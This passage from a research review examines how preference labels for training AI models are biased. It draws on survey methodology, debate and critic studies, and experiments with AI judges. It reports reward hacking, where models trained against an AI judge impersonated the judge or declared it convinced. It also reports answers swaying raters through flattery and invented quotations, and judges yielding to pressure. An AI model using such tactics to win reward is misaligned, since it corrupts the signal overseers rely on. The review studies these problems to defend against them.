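log-odds of a thumbs-up = effect of the content + effect of the style

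Suppose the effects of different styles have a standard deviation of 0.4. On this scale, the chance variation in a single rating has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The share of variance that lies between styles is then:

ρ = 0.4² / (0.4² + 3.29) ≈ 0.046

If 1,000 users rate answers in one style, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.046, or about 47. Their ratings are then about as informative about content as 21 ratings of answers that are each in a different style. If the developer divides the same users evenly among ten styles, that number rises to about 180. Collecting more ratings in a single style would hardly help, just as more interviews by the same interviewer would hardly help a survey.

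#### Using the results in training

Random assignment lets a developer measure the effect of style but does not remove it. If raters prefer warm answers, a reward model trained on their labels will still learn to reward warmth. The developer could subtract the estimated effect of each style from the scores. Unlike Arena's adjustment for style, this would not remove credit for useful detail, because the content would be the same in every style.

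Another option is to show both answers in the same style, so that any preference for the style cancels out. But the reward model would then see no comparisons between styles, so it might accidentally give one style a high score, and training could then push the system toward that style. Adding pairs with the same content in different styles, labelled as ties, would teach the reward model to treat the styles equally.

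Both methods assume that the developer wants style to have no effect. If a clear layout is part of a good answer, removing its effect would make the model worse. The developer has to decide separately for each style feature whether to remove its effect.

#### Where the design can fail

Problems with random assignment in survey research also arise in user feedback. People choose which chatbot to use, and a company may send harder requests to a stronger model. Even when a developer assigns response styles at random, most users never press a feedback button. If a warm style makes satisfied users more likely to press it, the share of ratings that are thumbs-up rises even though nobody's opinion has changed. The developer should compare how many people rate each style and ask a random sample of non-raters for a rating. Paid annotators mostly avoid this problem because they rate whatever they receive.

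Where random assignment is impossible, *The anchoring method* adjusts for differences between groups using a variable that is related to the answers of interest but that interviewers are unlikely to affect. For chatbots, that variable might be users' ratings of an earlier model they had all used. The adjustment depends on how good the variable is, so it is weaker than assigning styles at random.

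Checking that every version of an answer makes the same claims takes more work than rewriting the answer. University of Michigan guidance warns that adding interviewers can increase interviewer variance if it leaves less money for training and supervision. Similarly, if a developer adds too many styles to check properly, differences in content will look like effects of style. Some survey statisticians limit the cost by using interpenetration in only some areas, and a developer could use the same design for a small random share of its ratings.

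The comparison also measures only differences between the chosen styles. If every version flatters the user a little, the comparison won't detect it, so at least one version should be as plain as possible. Some influence can't be separated from the content, because removing a model's agreement with a false belief, or an invented quotation, changes the answer's claims.

### Publishing the instrument

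Since 2014, polling firms that join the American Association for Public Opinion Research's Transparency Initiative have agreed to publish details such as their question wording, recruitment and weighting. Eckman and colleagues cite an analysis by Nate Silver that found members' polls were more accurate than other firms' polls. Careful firms are probably more willing to publish their methods, so openness may not be the cause of the greater accuracy.

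For labelling, they recommend publishing the instructions, examples and question wording, along with information about the raters. Some developers have done much of this. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT included the labelling instructions and pictures of the rating screen. It also described how about 40 contractors were selected and reported that raters agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Of those who answered a demographic survey, 22 per cent were Filipino and 22 per cent Bangladeshi.

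D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude from OpenAI's public documents that current disclosure is too limited for outsiders to judge whose values a system reflects. They note that developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or reduce them to a single verdict. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none.

The 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI describe their human data in general terms. For example, the phrase "preference selection" in Anthropic's system card identifies the kind of work, but not what question raters answered or whether they could choose a tie. Outside researchers would need those details to repeat the rating task with different wording.

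Publishing everything would have drawbacks. Instructions may give competitors useful information, raters who know the test items can pass without paying attention, and a model trained on web text might learn what its raters reward. Developers could avoid most of these problems by publishing the questions, rating screen, selection methods and agreement rates while keeping the test items private. The detailed instructions are a harder case, because outsiders need to see them most and a model could exploit them most easily.

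### Verdicts

The evidence ratings in the table refer to whether each safeguard does the job described in the second column.

| Safeguard | Does it transfer? | Evidence from surveys and similar settings | Evidence from labelling and AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate form asks for the rating | With changes; matters mainly for user feedback | Moderate | Mixed; untested on modern chatbots |
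| Hiding the system's name | Yes, when comparing different companies' models | Moderate | Weak; in use, but benefit unmeasured |
| Random order and side | Yes | Strong | Moderate |
| Split-sample wording tests | Yes | Strong | Weak; small samples |
| Thinking aloud in pretests | Yes, for finding misunderstandings | Moderate | Untested |
| "No preference" option | Yes | Mixed | Moderate |
| Strength of preference | Yes, if training uses it | Not assessed here | Moderate |
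| Repeated items | With changes; misses steady influence | Strong | Moderate |
| Instructed attention checks | With changes; catches only careless raters | Moderate | Weak |
| Items with known answers | With changes; needs persuasive errors and factual questions | Limited; true answers rarely available | Moderate |
| Records of time and behaviour | With changes; measures effort, not persuasion | Moderate | Weak |
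| Selection and weighting | With changes; improves balance but fails to find resistant raters | Moderate | Weak |
| Rater training | With changes; suits shared standards | Weak | Weak |
| Higher pay or bonuses | Fails where raters cannot check the answer | Mixed | Weak; no effect from a small bonus |
| Random assignment of styles | With changes; fails for influence in the content | Strong | Untested as a routine safeguard |
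| Publishing the instrument | Yes, but only helps others find problems | Weak | Untested |

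## What protects raters when the influence is inside the answer?

A developer can word the question it asks raters neutrally, but this doesn't remove compliments, a confident tone or invented quotations from the answers. To be protected from these, raters need something besides the answer, such as an opposing argument, a source or another reader's criticism. Otherwise, the developer can try to correct the labels afterwards or replace the raters.

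### Hearing the other side

Political scientists have studied persuasion by framing, which means describing an issue so that one consideration stands out. In 2004 Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported experiments on questions such as whether an extremist group should be free to hold a rally. Support rose when people heard only about free speech and fell when they heard only about the risk of violence. When people heard both, they tended to choose the side that fitted their general political values.

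Competing frames cancel out only if they are about equally strong. Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed this in 2007 with experiments on urban growth and a hate group's rally, using frames that other people had already rated for persuasiveness. Two strong frames on opposite sides largely offset each other, but a strong frame beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often. Chong and Druckman also warned that a strong frame can rest on exaggeration or lies.

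*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) combined 138 framing experiments. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on political attitudes, but the effects were small in studies with competing frames.

Raters who compare two answers do not necessarily see arguments for both sides. In the bread example, Answer A does not address the two mistakes in Answer B, and when a user holds a false belief, both answers may endorse it. Raters may also have no settled view to return to, or their settled view may be the misconception that the answer endorses.

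Longer deliberation can change opinions a great deal. In a deliberative poll, a method James Fishkin developed, a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in moderated groups and questions experts from different sides. About 500 American voters did this over a long weekend in 2019. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country fell from 79 to 40 per cent.

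This shows that opinions change under those conditions, but not that they become more accurate. The discussion may also matter less than the materials. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed an Australian citizens' jury and reported in 2003 that jurors' views changed mostly while they were gathering information, before formal deliberation began.

### More time and better access to sources

Extra time helps raters if they can use it to check something. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, thorough checking would have taken at least five times as long per label. AISI lists the value of extra time as an open question, because slower rating also means less training data. It suggests that people should ideally decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices, since more thought is unlikely to settle the hardest ones.

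Giving raters the relevant source can save some of that time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this work. They focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5 per cent of the time.

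Raters working alone were right 69.3 per cent of the time on these sentences. Those who saw the search results and quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3 per cent of the time. Everyone could search the web, so the benefit came from having the evidence found and selected for them. Accuracy improved most where the fact-checker's verdict, which they did not see, was right, from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent, and was no worse where the verdict was wrong.

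The four-point gain is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, and the gain would not be statistically significant after a correction for nine comparisons. In a later round, when raters had more practice, the quotations made no detectable difference.

### AI-written critiques

An AI critic can point out flaws that a rater might miss. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that people working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but reported fewer that didn't exist.

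Critiques do not always help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI models in every role. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic made the judge more accurate in three of five pairings of models, and in those three it lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

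In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked the solution less often after the critic gave its opinion, and treated that opinion as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and human raters may behave differently. But a developer can test in advance whether the critic does better than unaided raters on items with known answers, and whether raters check what it tells them.

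Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal did not measurably help. One good critique may therefore be enough. For the bread question, that critique would identify the two wrong causes and explain how to check each one.

### When the assistant becomes a second influence

A rater who cannot check an answer may not be able to check a critique of it either. If the rater defers to the critic, the critic's mistakes enter the labels. People who check AI-suggested labels face the same risk, but here the suggestion is about which answer to reward.

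Jain and colleagues measured the effect of deference. When raters saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well as its quotations, they were right about 86 per cent of the time when the verdict was right, compared with 71 per cent without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone. Showing raters the verdict with a confidence score also led them to rely on the verdict too much, even though the score was fairly accurate and the instructions warned that the verdict could be wrong.

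The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right:

change in accuracy = q × gain − (1 − q) × loss

Here q is the share of items the assistant judges correctly, the gain is how much raters improve on those items, and the loss is how much worse they do on the rest. If q is about 0.6 and the gain is 15 points, a loss of about 22 points would cancel the benefit. Jain and colleagues found no reliable overall improvement from showing verdicts.

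A better assistant improves this balance. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, even raters who copied every verdict would be right just as often. But all their mistakes would be the assistant's. A model trained on their labels would receive high rewards for any kind of wrong answer that the assistant tended to approve.

The value of assistance also changes as raters learn. During the research, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. By then, seeing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate on the difficult sentences than they were when working alone. A developer who tested an assistant only once, on new raters, would have missed this change.

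One possible remedy is to have raters record their own judgement before they see any advice. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and others in which measures of this kind reduced overreliance. Recording the first judgement would also let the developer see which labels the assistant changed.

### Debate between two models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which is right. Each system then has a reason to expose the other's errors. In a debate about the bread, one model would have to defend all nine causes while the other attacked the weakest.

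*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made debate look promising. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not see the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after talking to a single adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer, and 60 per cent with no help.

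Ordinary RLHF is closer to the single-adviser setup than to debate, because the rater reads an answer and nobody argues against it. Khan and colleagues also had models generate several arguments and keep the one that a preference model scored as most persuasive, which resembles training on approval. This selection made AI judges more accurate when two models debated, but less accurate when a single model advised them, because the adviser became relatively better at defending wrong answers.

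However, this success relied on debaters having a text that the judges could not see and on software that verified their quotations. Khan and colleagues say that without verification, a dishonest debater could make up another version of the story. In an earlier study, people who could read the story scored about 89 per cent. If a source exists and raters have time to read it, giving it to them may therefore work as well as a debate.

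Later human studies used questions people already had beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In both studies, judges answered before and after reading the arguments.

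| Study | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story (unaided accuracy measured separately) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science and technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In the COVID-19 study, judges who had been right switched to the wrong answer in about half of the 140 sessions where a single adviser wrongly contradicted them. Judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer in about three-quarters of the 83 sessions where the adviser was right, so people were somewhat more open to true arguments than false ones. Debate reduced the harm from wrong advisers among people with mainstream views. For sceptics, its advantage over a single adviser was 4.7 points, which could have been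 chance.

Carro and colleagues' 16-point gain is harder to interpret. The debate group started below 50 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing, so people who merely lost confidence and guessed would also have improved. With about 90 people in the group, its final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is also compatible with guessing. Two other groups read similar debates before a discussion, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Together, the three groups suggest a real improvement of perhaps ten points, which still leaves many verdicts wrong.

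Some experiments have found no benefit from showing people opposing arguments. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. Jain and colleagues gave one group of raters two opposing fact-checks of each sentence. These raters did no better than people working alone, and significantly worse than those who saw only search results and quotations. They may have ignored the fact-checks, which were long and contradicted each other.

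*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had suggested that debate might amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to change their mind could benefit from hearing a bias exposed, but one who accepts any evidence for their existing view would reward debaters for supplying more of it. Irving and Askell offered this as an intuition. The weaker result among COVID-19 sceptics is consistent with it, but the difference between the groups is too uncertain to confirm it.

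#### Discussing the debate or voting on it

Carro and colleagues also had some people discuss a debate in small groups before answering again. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. Combining people's separate answers helped more. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, and weighting each vote by the voter's stated confidence raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

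The voting figures come from a reanalysis of answers that people had given individually, so they need a new test. They also depend on confidence being informative, which it was here. Among judges at least 75 per cent confident after a debate, about 74 per cent were right. AISI asks whether weighting labels by raters' confidence would improve alignment, and these results are a modest reason to try it. But if an answer made raters wrongly confident, their labels would get extra weight.

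### Adjusting for style afterwards

A developer who cannot prevent a feature from swaying raters can try to remove its effect afterwards, as Arena does with length and formatting when it ranks models. With a reward model, the developer estimates how much each feature raises an answer's score and subtracts that amount.

As with Arena's rankings, the adjustment can remove credit for useful detail as well as padding. Suppose an extra unit of length adds b to the log-odds of winning just because raters are impressed by long answers. Suppose too that longer answers tend to be more complete, and that this completeness adds c per unit. If nothing else in the formula measures completeness, the estimated weight on length is roughly:

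estimated weight = b + c

If b is 0.10 and c is 0.15, the adjustment subtracts 0.25 for each unit of length, even though 0.15 of that was deserved. A concise answer could then beat a more complete one that raters were right to prefer. Arena's formula can make this error because it has no separate term for the quality of an individual answer.

Randomly assigning styles to the same content would separate b from c, but ordinary preference datasets contain no such experiment. Agreement with the user is especially hard to adjust for, because penalizing all agreement would also penalize a model for confirming something true.

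Adjustment also misses any feature that nobody has measured. Wu examined thirteen surface features of answers, including word count, punctuation and list items, but none that measures whether a quotation is real or a confident claim is true. For a reward model trained on the original labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16. Length therefore accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in scores, and removing its effect would leave almost everything else that raters had rewarded.

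Training can make this gap worse. If a penalty on length removes the reward for padding, a model can still raise its reward by sounding more certain or telling users they are right. A developer would have to keep looking for new features that sway raters as the model changed, and would probably notice each one only after training had made it common.

### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges cost far less than people, do not get tired and can be more accurate. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of people. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges reading COVID-19 debates were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the researchers had them imitate particular people. Without these personas, they were right 69.8 per cent of the time, about the same as human judges.

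A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of questions does not show whether an answer can sway it. Wu tested this more directly with fifteen models from eight companies, using 200 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. Each model chose the better answer in a pair and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. The test adapts the choice-blindness experiment in which people noticed only 9 per cent of swaps.

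Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false account in at most 1.5 per cent of trials. The other six accepted it in between 4 and 33 per cent. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier choice and explanation were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only a letter at first, four became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, while six models still caught nearly every misstatement.

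Wu then described each model's choice correctly but told it that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. The median model abandoned its choice in 91.4 per cent of trials. This figure covers thirteen models and excludes two others, because a coding error had also given those two a false account of their choice. So models that could correct a mistake about their own past choice usually abandoned that choice when someone disagreed with it.

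Giving way was not always an error, since many of these pairs are close and a judge might reasonably treat someone else's opinion as evidence. But the objection gave no reasons, and a judge that nearly always accepts such an objection provides little independent information. Newer models may give way less often.

An answer can contain text that pressures an AI judge, even though a judge in a training pipeline would not normally receive a message telling it to reconsider. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models trained against an AI judge learned tactics such as impersonating the judge or announcing that the judge was convinced.

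AI judges can also sway one another. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing beliefs, had them read a debate, and then had them discuss it in groups of three. Judges in the minority changed their answers more often than those in the majority. A judge outnumbered two to one gave up a right answer 25.8 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7 per cent of the time. In groups of seven different models, the pattern reversed and discussion improved accuracy. Using different models may therefore help, although the researchers had assigned the judges their beliefs.

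A developer who replaces human raters with an automated judge also needs another way to check that the judge is right. Agreement with human raters is a poor test, because the judge may share their weaknesses. It is better to check the judge against known facts or whether code works, but for questions that can't be checked this way, the developer has to return to human judgement.

A compromise is to let the AI decide when it is confident and send the remaining cases to people. In Jain and colleagues' study, this raised accuracy from 87.7 per cent for the AI alone to 89.3 per cent, and to 91.3 per cent when the people also saw search results and quotations. Practice may explain part of the last gain, because the assisted ratings came from a later round.

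Under this arrangement, people rated only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the others. No rater would have seen those mistakes, which made up about three-quarters of the errors left in the best version of the system. A model trained on these verdicts would be rewarded for any falsehood that the AI judge confidently accepted, however well people rated their share.
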